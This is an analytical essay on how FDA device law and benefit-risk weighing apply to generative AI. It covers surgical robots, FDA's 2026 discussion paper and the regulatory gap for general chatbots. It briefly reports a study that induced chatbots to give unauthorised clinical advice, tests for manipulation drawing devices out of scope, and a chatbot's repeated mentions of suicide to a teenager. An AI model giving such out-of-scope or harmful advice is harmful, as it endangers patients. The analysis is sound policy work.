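| Ultrasound for examining soft tissue | Helping to tell benign from malignant breast lesions | New use | A false negative could delay a biopsy |
| Catheter for reaching blood vessels | Reaching blood vessels of the nervous system | Within the general use | Doctors already had extensive clinical data |
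| Radiofrequency device for destroying soft tissue in urology | Treating prostate cancer | New use | Success depends on the patient's health, not just the destruction of tissue |
| Laser for resurfacing skin | Removing wrinkles | Within the general use | The measure of success is very similar |

FDA has no firm rule and has sometimes made exceptions. It did not require full premarket approval for manufacturers to claim that condoms prevented HIV transmission, because the potential public health benefit was large and condoms had a good safety record. Most companies that ask to add a specific use through the 510(k) route succeed, sometimes after supplying clinical data.

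A similar approach could work for AI. A developer might offer a model for general writing on fairly light evidence, but need much stronger evidence before claiming that it detects cancer. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related idea from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which uses "use-case profiles" to adapt its AI guidance to sectors such as finance and healthcare.

But FDA's method starts when a company wants to make a claim. It works well against exaggerated benefits, because a company usually has to advertise a benefit to profit from it. No developer advertises that its model helps people write malware, so the most worrying uses of a general-purpose model would never come up for review this way.

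In its 2020 guidance on multiple function device products, FDA treats each distinct purpose of a product as a separate function, so software that stores, transfers and analyses medical data has three. FDA reviews the functions that need its authorisation and considers the others only for how they affect the reviewed ones, for instance whether a calendar on the same phone could use up memory that a heart monitor needs. A company can also lock a software function that it has not submitted for review, as FDA notes in the Federal Register, and obtain any required authorisation before unlocking it.

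This is probably the most promising precedent for AI, because FDA can judge one part of a product without judging the whole. However, it requires that the parts be separable. A general-purpose model answers medical questions and writes code with the same learned weights, and an update meant to improve one ability may change the other. An engineer can switch off a locked function, but when a developer blocks some requests to a model, the underlying ability usually remains.

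### Surgical robots and cancer

With most surgical robots, a surgeon at a console controls mechanical arms, whose instruments enter the patient through small cuts. FDA has usually cleared these systems for broad categories of surgery. According to Innolitics, one clearance for instruments used with Intuitive's da Vinci, a widely used robot, covers urologic, gynaecological and general keyhole surgery, among other categories. The clearance restricts the instruments to trained physicians, who are supposed to follow the specific procedures in the instructions. FDA still authorises robots this way. In July 2026 it allowed Johnson & Johnson to sell a robot for various general surgeries, including appendectomies, as BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026) reports.

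Operations in the same broad category can have different purposes. A hysterectomy is a gynaecological operation whether or not the patient has cancer, but if she does, the main aim is to keep her alive. In *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021), FDA acknowledged that it had cleared robots for hysterectomy and for prostate and colon surgery, all common in cancer patients, after only 30 days of follow-up. That is long enough to count many surgical complications but much too short to show whether a cancer comes back.

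Surgeons also began using robots for mastectomy, the removal of a breast, a use FDA had not authorised. In February 2019, FDA published *Caution When Using Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Women's Health*, warning patients and doctors that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of robots for mastectomy or for preventing or treating cancer.

There was little evidence of actual harm. Fitzgerald, in *FDA Warns of Use of Robotic-Assisted Technology for Mastectomy*, quotes FDA as citing "limited, preliminary evidence" that robotic surgery might reduce long-term survival in breast and cervical cancer. In a statement issued the same day, FDA (2019) mentioned a few injury reports and one limited report of possibly lower survival after robotic surgery for cervical cancer.

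The best-known study of the question at the time was a randomised trial of 631 women with early cervical cancer, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018. After four and a half years, 86 per cent of the women who had keyhole surgery were alive and free of cancer, compared with 96.5 per cent of those who had open surgery. Only about one in six of the keyhole operations used a robot, so the trial could not show much about robots in particular, but it showed that surgeons could widely adopt a less invasive technique before anyone discovered that it controlled the cancer less well.

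Intuitive said that some surgeons were unsure what the warning covered. FDA published answers to their questions. The confusion is understandable, because FDA had cleared robots for operations that surgeons commonly perform on cancer patients, but now said it had not authorised the robots for cancer.

In its 2021 update, FDA repeated the warning about mastectomy and said it knew of allegations that researchers were running trials without the approval they needed. It required such trials to track recurrence and survival. RAPS's *FDA updates safety communication* quotes Intuitive's reply that surgeons, clinicians and patients should discuss the options and their risks together.

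FDA has since accepted some longer-term evidence. Intuitive announced that FDA had cleared a revised label for robotic prostate removal, supported by data from ordinary medical practice. The company suggested that similar studies could assess long-term survival after other cancer operations.

In December 2025 FDA cleared a model of the da Vinci surgical robot for nipple-sparing mastectomy, which removes the breast tissue but keeps the nipple. The company's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics (2025), describes testing on a cadaver and a randomised trial with 26 patients in the robotic group and 27 in the open-surgery group. One patient in the robotic group had a serious adverse event, compared with six in the open-surgery group, but with groups this small, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally safe. The robotic operation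 took about 128 minutes per breast, compared with 85 for open surgery. One patient in the open-surgery group had tumour at the edge of the removed tissue, and none in the robotic group did.

The summary contains no results on recurrence or survival, and the groups were too small to show much about either. If, for example, cancer returned in 5 per cent of breasts after one operation and 10 per cent after the other, researchers would expect about one recurrence in the first group and three in the second, since each group had 27 cancerous breasts. The American Society of Breast Surgeons (2026) reports that a randomised trial of the same two operations ended before reaching its planned enrolment because FDA had cleared the device, though researchers will follow the participants for five years.

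In *Citizen Petition*, Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon (2026) asked FDA, on behalf of a patient-safety group, to withdraw the new use until long-term cancer data exist. They also complained that FDA removed its 2019 and 2021 warnings from its website in 2024 without explanation. They argued that clearing the device in the middle of a trial weakened the incentive to collect the evidence FDA had said was missing.

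They seem to have a point about consistency. In 1998 FDA gave "cutting soft tissue vs. treating breast cancer" as an example of a major difference between uses. In 2025 it cleared Intuitive's mastectomy label on a submission stating that the change did not alter the robot's intended use. FDA may have cleared it because the label names a procedure and does not claim that the robot improves survival. But a woman with breast cancer has a mastectomy mainly to get rid of the cancer.

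### Whether a trained user can make up for a general label

Someone could read these precedents as encouraging for general-purpose AI. FDA has never needed a complete list of what surgeons will do with a scalpel, a laser or a robot. It clears the tool for a broad function, asks for more evidence when a company makes a specific claim, and issues warnings when people go too far. On this view, regulators have managed even though device uses were never fully specified.

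FDA can leave a surgical tool's intended use general because a surgeon with years of training decides the specific use before each operation. The surgeon also considers the alternatives for that patient and obtains consent. A surgeon who chooses carelessly may lose their licence or be successfully sued.

Under FDA's labelling rules, in eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, a device normally needs directions that would let an ordinary person use it safely for its intended purposes. Prescription devices are exempt, on the grounds that nobody could write such directions for them and that a licensed practitioner will supervise their use. Nobody could write safe directions for every use of a general-purpose model either, but the public can use one without a practitioner.

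The premise can survive in a weaker form, in which the manufacturer does not have to specify every use in advance if a competent and accountable person specifies each one before it happens. For example, a hospital that buys a model for one task and checks the results would meet this condition, but someone at home asking a chatbot about chest pain would not. A criminal who uses a model to write malware has specified the use precisely, but that use should count against releasing the model.

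The robot case also suggests that training cannot make up for missing evidence, though a trained professional can match a known benefit to the right patient. The surgeons who adopted robotic cancer surgery were specialists and could judge bleeding, pain and recovery from their own patients. They could not easily see a difference of a few percentage points in long-term survival, because a single surgeon treats too few patients and may lose touch with many of them.

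As robots make more of the decisions during an operation, a surgeon's judgement can do less to compensate for a broad label, so FDA may soon be less able to rely on it. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that FDA released draft guidance in September 2026 on what companies should submit for these systems. FDA also scheduled a workshop for early December on the benefits and risks of robots that can act autonomously or under remote control.

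## How device regulators are handling generative AI

A phone app might let users enter a herb and a drug they want to take together, then summarise what the medical literature reports about interactions between them. FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules against apps like this because the risk is low. If the company rebuilds the app with generative AI, which produces new text or images from patterns in its training data, the app might start recommending a different combination, even if its label stays the same. That would be treatment advice, which the company never meant to offer.

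In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its digital health advisory committee, FDA wrote that generative AI's ability to handle new and varied tasks could greatly benefit health care. It warned that the same ability can cause "difficulty in confirming the bounds of a device's intended use". If FDA cannot tell where a device's intended use ends, it will struggle to decide how risky the device is and which rules apply.

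A generative device can go beyond its stated use even when everyone follows the instructions, whereas with the surgical robots and the cough medicine, people took the product beyond its stated use. Another of FDA's examples is software that summarises a conversation between a doctor and a patient. Generative systems sometimes hallucinate, producing false content that can look authentic, so the summary could include a diagnosis the doctor never raised.

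A manufacturer can therefore specify a single narrow use, as the device argument requires, and still be unable to guarantee that the device will stay within it. FDA's position in 2024 was that manufacturers would need to adequately demonstrate the bounds of that use. Its next paper on the subject includes some ideas for doing so.

### The 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. The paper does not change policy or specify what evidence manufacturers should submit, and it leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that many people had expected draft guidance and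 that formal policy may be months or years away.

The FDA suggests judging the risk of each software function by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, describes the scale of independence. At the low end, the software provides information that points to no particular action, such as a heart disease risk score. Next, it provides information that directs an action, such as urging someone to seek emergency care. Further along, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the far end it acts alone.

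The harm from a wrong output can matter more than how independently the software acts. Software that only gives advice is low risk when it suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash, but high risk when it advises on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department or on how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection would rank as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

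FDA considers the substance of an output more important than its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. FDA would also look at realistic conversations as a whole, since a chat can begin with general facts about insulin and gradually move towards recommending a dose.

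Over-caution counts as a risk too. Not sending someone with a heart attack to hospital is an obvious failure, but a device that sends everybody there wastes resources, frightens people and may teach them to ignore its advice.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison works for severity, but independence is a weaker stand-in for probability because it affects whether a person will catch an error, but not how often the software makes one. A fairly independent device that is almost never wrong could be safer than one that only gives advice but is wrong one time in ten. FDA could use the scales to decide how much evidence to ask for, but it would still need a separate benefit-risk determination because the scales leave out benefit.

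FDA received more than 500 comments on these ideas, with competing views on the best approach, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales in principle in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but says FDA has given no objective criteria for placing a device on either. Without such criteria, two companies could describe similar products differently, and FDA's reviewers would have no common standard for checking them. The Chamber also worries that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products with the categories in mind instead of the actual risk.

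FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than the same functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an output. The Chamber objects to presuming this, arguing that a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a medication immediately. Those tools do differ, but the scale for independence already separates them. If a patient and a doctor receive the same wrong recommendation to change a dose, the doctor still seems more likely to notice the error.

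### Testing competence when nobody can test every use

Manufacturers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its possible inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA thinks the range for generative devices may be "too large for such testing to be practical". Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can be combined in more than a million ways, and a question about each combination can be phrased in many ways.

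FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to devices that borrows from how medicine trains and licenses doctors. No examiner can test a medical student on every patient they will meet, so medical schools and licensing boards test a range of abilities, supervise the student's early work and then trust them with new cases.

Innolitics names three papers that FDA cites for the idea of evaluating generative AI through a system modelled on medical training: a paper by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026); a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026); and a paper by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Eglovitch quotes FDA as saying that two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device frameworks to evaluate effectively. Those studies proposed licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation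 and public reporting. FDA's version is more cautious because it would adapt the idea to device law and keep the evaluation tied to each device's intended use.

The evaluation would start with benchmarking, which runs the device through large sets of standard tests without involving patients. FDA lists ten elements that these tests might cover, and manufacturers would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

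| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Whether the device escalates in time, and whether it escalates too often or too rarely |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation can draw the device outside its purpose, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
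| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Whether the device asks follow-up questions and considers enough possible diagnoses |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language and whether users come to trust the device too much |
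| Generalisability | Robustness | Whether results hold up across repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Different groups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic devices only | Acting safely | Planning within safe limits, noticing faulty tools and stopping for human approval before irreversible steps |

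Agentic devices are ones that can plan and carry out several steps, often using other software.

The test for staying within scope bears most directly on intended use. FDA would ask what use the company intends and also measure how reliably the device keeps to it. Suppose an insulin assistant blocks 99 out of 100 attempts to get advice about other drugs. Someone has to decide whether the remaining 1 per cent is acceptable, and the benefit of good insulin advice doesn't obviously justify bad advice about something else. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, a determined user who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

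FDA wants manufacturers to fix their methods and acceptance criteria before testing, and wants graders to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. It would apply the same rule to language models used as graders. It also recognises that public benchmarks can mislead, because the answers may have been in a model's training data or the test may have become so easy that every system scores near the top. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, FDA asks whether qualified third parties could help by keeping test data confidential.

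Lenz raises a more basic problem with the criteria. Manufacturers normally derive them from a device's design requirements, which state what the device has to do. Without those requirements, it is hard to explain why a test's pass mark should be 90 per cent instead of 95, which limits the test's value. Lenz finds no discussion of how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary, and suggests that this question should come before any about risk or testing.

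### From the test bench to the clinic

FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real use, so the approach would add what it calls clinical confirmation. A manufacturer could run the device on past patients' data. It could also run the device in a live clinic while hiding the outputs from the people providing care, which FDA calls shadow deployment. Other options are to have actors play patients or to ask clinicians to judge how the device handles real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, though FDA does not expect every device to need one.

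These studies also need something to compare the device with, but an open-ended medical question may have no single right answer. FDA suggests using the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. It also asks whether manufacturers should sometimes compare the device with what a patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care.

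The last comparison fits FDA's usual practice of considering the alternatives, and it could favour generative devices in places with few doctors. The median clinician is a more awkward standard because different doctors tend to make different mistakes, and a doctor who keeps making the same mistake harms only their own patients. A device with the same average error rate may repeat one mistake in every clinic that uses it.

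FDA would evaluate the finished product that patients or doctors use, with its instructions, safeguards and screens, instead of the foundation model alone. This makes sense because a company can make the same model much safer or more dangerous by changing those additions. A good benchmark score for a general-purpose model would therefore be unlikely to show that a medical product built on it is competent.

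The comparison with doctors has limits. A person who passes a medical exam usually has abilities the exam never tested, such as noticing that a patient looks frightened or that a form has the wrong name on it. A language model might answer hard exam questions well but fail when someone rewords an easy one, which is presumably why FDA lists robustness as a separate element. The Chamber makes a related objection to the word "competency", which it says could imply a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care.

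FDA also wants to tie the tests to intended use, so its approach may differ less from the Chamber's than it seems to. But the Chamber's approach keeps the link between evidence and use, which the argument for accepting a device's residual risk depends on. A broad finding of competence could encourage people to trust a device on untested tasks.

A licence also makes a doctor accountable, whereas somebody else has to take responsibility for a device. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have lobbied FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers would obviously benefit from this, but it would be unfair to hold doctors responsible for mistakes they could not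 have detected.

The comparison also raises a legal problem, because FDA does not generally regulate doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion between regulators.

The argument over whether FDA needs new tools began before the discussion paper. After the advisory committee's 2024 meeting, the device industry group AdvaMed said FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

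### The model underneath the device

Many medical companies will build on another company's foundation model. They may not know what data the developer trained it on, how the developer tested it or when it will change. FDA's existing guidance on off-the-shelf software says a manufacturer that uses it gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety. That responsibility is heavy with a foundation model, because an update could change how the device answers every question.

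FDA's proposed solution is a voluntary master file. The model's developer would send FDA confidential information, and a device company with the developer's permission could refer to the file in its own application. The file might cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and its performance for different groups of patients. It could also contain a commitment to give notice of updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that this is similar to an arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule can tell FDA the capsule's ingredients without telling the drug company.

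A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective. One weakness is that filing is voluntary. FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. A developer that earns most of its money outside medicine may see little reason to show a regulator its training data.

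The capsule comparison also fails because a drug company can usually buy the same capsule next year, while an AI developer may replace or retire a model within months. FDA asks how device companies should detect and respond to such changes. Device companies could negotiate for advance notice or for the right to stay on a fixed version, and they could repeat the original benchmarks after each update.

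FDA already lets manufacturers describe some future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews in advance so that they do not need a new application for each one. Hall Render points out that this is difficult because nobody can fully specify in advance how a developer will change its next model. In 2024 FDA said it had never authorised an "unlocked" AI device, meaning one whose model keeps learning during use.

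### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

Perhaps the most important idea in the discussion paper is that FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model changed. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and automatic checks could test for declining performance as patients, data or the model changed.

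Innolitics strongly supports requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward, which its representative proposed at FDA's 2024 meeting. The company argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a product in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Monitoring also lets a company postpone much of the cost until it has some revenue. The argument is persuasive for products that change every few months, though Innolitics's clients would save money if FDA accepted it.

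Monitoring finds a problem only after patients have been exposed to it, and may take months to do so. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error in one conversation out of 1,000. A company that tested 1,000 realistic conversations before sale would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no such error. If patients then had 50,000 conversations a month, the device would make about 50 dangerous errors a month. Clinicians who reviewed a random 500 conversations each month would have only a 39 per cent chance of finding an error in the first month. After three months their chance would be 78 per cent, but by then the device would have made about 150 dangerous errors. Reviewers could do better by concentrating on high-risk conversations, if they could identify which ones were high-risk.

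FDA's benefit-risk guidance is a precedent for this trade, since it already allows reviewers to rely on data collected after approval. Lenz says that in her experience FDA has been reluctant to do this. It did so for the SetPoint implant's redesigned charger, but a trial had already tested the implant itself. She thinks some of the ideas for controlling generative devices after sale may require new legal powers.

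FDA has also begun a pilot programme called TEMPO, which lets companies sell devices without prior authorisation while they collect data from ordinary use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot could show how well monitoring works, but it is worrying that people in therapy would be at risk if the monitoring works badly.

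### Whether FDA has authorised a generative device

Published accounts disagree on whether FDA has authorised any generative AI device. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was generative. Innolitics, however, says FDA cleared a product from UpDoc (K253281) on 23 December 2025. *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, a page by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, describes that product as the first large language model to become a medical device.

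UpDoc's founders had earlier led a Stanford trial of a voice assistant that helped people adjust their long-acting insulin. IntuitionLabs reports that when UpDoc announced its product in 2024, it said the system was built on several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

The disagreement may be about which devices count as generative. FDA's 2024 definition covers devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Innolitics describes the cleared UpDoc product as conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside, which suggests that fixed rules determine the treatment and the language model handles the conversation. It would be reasonable to say either that this device uses a language model or that its medical function is not generative. The spokesperson's statement is hard to accept without a distinction like this, because a device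 that talks to patients through a language model seems to depend on that model for its functionality.

UpDoc's design also suggests how a manufacturer can limit a product's intended use even when the underlying model has no such limit. The company leaves the dangerous decision to fixed rules that FDA can inspect, and a clinician supervises the result. FDA cleared the product through the 510(k) route. Relying on fixed rules gives up much of what makes generative AI attractive, because the rules cover only the situations someone wrote into them.

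### Why general chatbots stay outside the rules

None of this currently applies when a member of the public asks ChatGPT or Claude about chest pain. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are outside the FDA's authority. Yet one study found that nearly a quarter of people who use language models had used one for mental health.

Software counts as a device only if somebody intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The developer of a general chatbot offers it for almost any use and typically adds a disclaimer that it does not replace a doctor. The American test of intended use allows FDA to disregard a disclaimer, but FDA has not so far used the test to bring general chatbots under device law. A disclaimer therefore helps to keep a chatbot from counting as a device, but if the chatbot were a device, FDA might decide that a similar sentence, such as "talk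 to your doctor", did nothing to lower its risk.

US law also excludes some software that supports health professionals' decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, under guidance updated in January 2026, the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement without replacing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A chatbot for doctors might qualify if it showed its evidence clearly enough for a doctor to check, but a chatbot for patients would not, because no professional would be there to review its recommendations.

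A separate exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. FDA has recently loosened some limits on wellness products. In 2024, the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that analyses users' data and gives personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to FDA. Advice to eat fewer sweets can be hard to distinguish from advice on managing diabetes when both are based on someone's blood sugar.

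The exclusions matter more because general chatbots can give more than general information. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether they could induce two popular language models to provide the kind of decision support that FDA regulates as a device. Both models readily did so across a range of clinical scenarios, although neither had FDA authorisation for that use. They concluded that regulation would be needed if health services formally deployed such models. They tested the type of advice, not its quality, so their results do not show that the advice would have harmed anyone.

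In its 2024 paper, FDA said it focuses its oversight on software that analyses a particular patient's information and recommends a diagnosis or treatment to that patient. A general chatbot can produce the same recommendation without that oversight. OpenAI moved closer to what FDA regulates when it introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026. BioWorld's *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* suggests that FDA could regulate the product when professionals use it.

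International standards do not yet fill the gap. ISO/TS 24971-2:2026, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, excludes large language models.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative health tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. His proposal would remove a perverse incentive to avoid marketing a model for a specific medical use. At present, a company has to show FDA that a model's benefits outweigh its risks if it offers the model specifically for adjusting insulin doses, but it doesn't have to show FDA anything if it offers a general-purpose model that answers questions about those doses.

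## Whether benefits can be added up across open-ended uses

If a regulator asked the developer of a general-purpose model to show that the model's benefits outweigh its risks, the developer would have to add up benefits from thousands of uses, many of which it has never heard of. A device manufacturer has to measure the benefit of only one use, or a few.

A product's expected net benefit can be written as a sum:

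expected net benefit = Σ fᵢ × (bᵢ − hᵢ)

Here *i* stands for one way of using the product, *f* is how often people use it that way, *b* is the average benefit each time, and *h* is the average harm each time, including harm to other people. Σ means adding up the results across all uses.

The sum for the SetPoint implant has one term, which is the relief from arthritis minus the harm from surgery and stimulation. Weighing the relief against the harm takes judgement, but nobody has to consider other uses of the implant. The sum for a surgical laser might have five or ten terms, one for each use.

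Nobody can complete the list of uses for a general-purpose model, and it changes whenever users find a new way to use the model or a company connects it to new software. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts cannot list even the relevant events. That may be too strong, since an analyst can still put a rough range on a broad category such as cyberattacks. But a use that nobody thought of counts as zero in the sum, however harmful it is.

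The next table shows how much one rare use can matter. The numbers are invented and describe a million uses of an imaginary model.

| Use | Uses per million | Net benefit per use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and homework | 600,000 | $1 | $600,000 |
| Programming | 300,000 | $4 | $1,200,000 |
| Health questions | 100,000 | $2 | $200,000 |
| Help with a serious attack | 1 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
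| All uses | About 1,000,000 | | $1,000,000 |

If three uses in a million, rather than one, helped with an attack, the total would fall from a gain of $1 million to a loss of $1 million, although almost all uses would be as good as before. The developer would also struggle to tell which rate was the true one, because a random sample of 100,000 conversations would usually contain no attacks at either rate.

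The formula also assigns each harm to a single use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that harm often builds up over many uses. They cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times over months of separate chats. A reviewer who scored one chat at a time could miss much of the danger.

### Pooling benefits or matching them to risks

Even someone with a complete table would have to decide which benefits may count against which risks. People who pool benefits weigh all of a model's benefits against all its harms, so they would release the imaginary model at one attack per million uses because the total is positive. People who match benefits to risks would first ask what users would lose if the developer removed the help with attacks. If students would still get the same help with homework, that benefit could not justify letting the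 model help with attacks.

Matching is an established idea in medical research. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes component analysis, in which a committee reviews each procedure in a trial separately and may not use the benefits of one to justify the risks of another. Relias Media's *Weigh risks/benefits under component analysis model* gives the example of a drug trial in children that adds repeated blood samples and a night in hospital purely to gain scientific knowledge. The children gain nothing from the samples, so the committee can't use the drug's possible benefits to justify the risk of taking them.

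A rival approach, the net risks test, is a little looser. The committee identifies the risks that a procedure's own benefits do not offset, and may accept them if they are low and the study is valuable enough to society. It then checks that these risks are not excessive in total. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* defends both approaches, arguing that a committee judging a whole trial at once will overlook some of these risks.

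American courts face a similar choice when someone claims that a product's design was defective. According to *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, a survey of appeal court decisions, judges generally describe the test as weighing the whole product's risks against its usefulness, but juries ordinarily weigh only the costs and benefits of the particular safety feature the manufacturer left out. For example, a car's usefulness for getting to work does not excuse a fuel tank that catches fire if a cheap shield would have prevented the fire.

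Pooling has the odd consequence that more benefit from one use can justify tolerating more harm from an unrelated use. If students asked the imaginary model for twice as much homework help, its benefits would rise by $600,000, and the developer could then tolerate 2.6 attacks instead of two.

But sometimes a developer can remove a risk only by withdrawing the model. Users would then lose all of its benefits, including the homework help, so matching gives the same answer as pooling. Risk managers in other fields also pool to some extent. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much.

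The two approaches are at least partly compatible because they suit different decisions. Matching helps a developer decide whether to add a safeguard, and pooling helps it decide whether to release the model once the worthwhile safeguards are in place. European device law already requires manufacturers to reduce risk first and then weigh the benefits against the risk that remains. A developer that cites a model's total benefits to justify leaving out a safeguard has skipped the risk-reduction step.

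### Software flaws as a test case

Matching is easy when a safeguard affects only the harmful use. It is harder with an ability such as finding software flaws, because attackers exploit the same flaws that defenders need to find and repair.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, compare harms and benefits numerically. They divide the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from legitimate use, then multiply by how many times more strongly a safeguard affects misuse than legitimate use. If the result is above one, the safeguard prevents more harm than it removes in benefit.

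Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misuse does half as much harm as legitimate use does good. A filter for questions about weapons might stop 80 per cent of the misuse and 1 per cent of the legitimate use. The harm prevented would be 40 times the good lost (0.5 × 80 ÷ 1), so the filter would be worth having. A filter for questions about software flaws would probably be much less precise, because a security engineer testing her own company's network may type the same question as a criminal planning to break into it. If that filter stopped 60 per cent of the misuse and 50 per cent of the legitimate use, the harm prevented would be only 0.6 times the good lost (0.5 × 60 ÷ 50), and the filter would do more harm than good.

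The developer still can't count homework help in favour of keeping the ability to find flaws under matching, but it can count every flaw that defenders would repair, because the filter would block some of that work. Pooling would let the developer count the homework help too, so it might keep the ability even if attackers gained far more from it than defenders did. Matching seems clearly better here, though it requires an estimate of how much each side gains.

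Security researchers have mostly favoured developing tools like these. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) gives two of their reasons: the functions that attackers misuse also protect people such as dissidents and journalists, and people have to study the tools to learn how to limit the harm. Anderljung and Hazell add that, with enough effort, defenders could eventually become invulnerable if flawless code is possible. Until then, much depends on whether defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

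The answer also depends on what engineers can remove. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that developers can filter training data so that a model robustly lacks knowledge of a complex scientific domain. A developer might therefore be able to remove much of a model's knowledge of virology while keeping its programming ability. Removing the ability to find security flaws would be harder, because a programmer who cannot recognise a flaw will struggle to write secure code. If a more precise method is invented, a risk that was acceptable under matching may stop being acceptable, even though the model is as useful and as dangerous as before.

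### What researchers have measured

Both approaches need figures for benefit, which researchers usually produce for one use at a time. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less experienced workers gained the most. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

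Health studies come closer to the evidence FDA would want. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, in a project run by OpenAI and the clinics' operator, Penda Health. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits judged that clinicians with an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. But patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they said they felt better.

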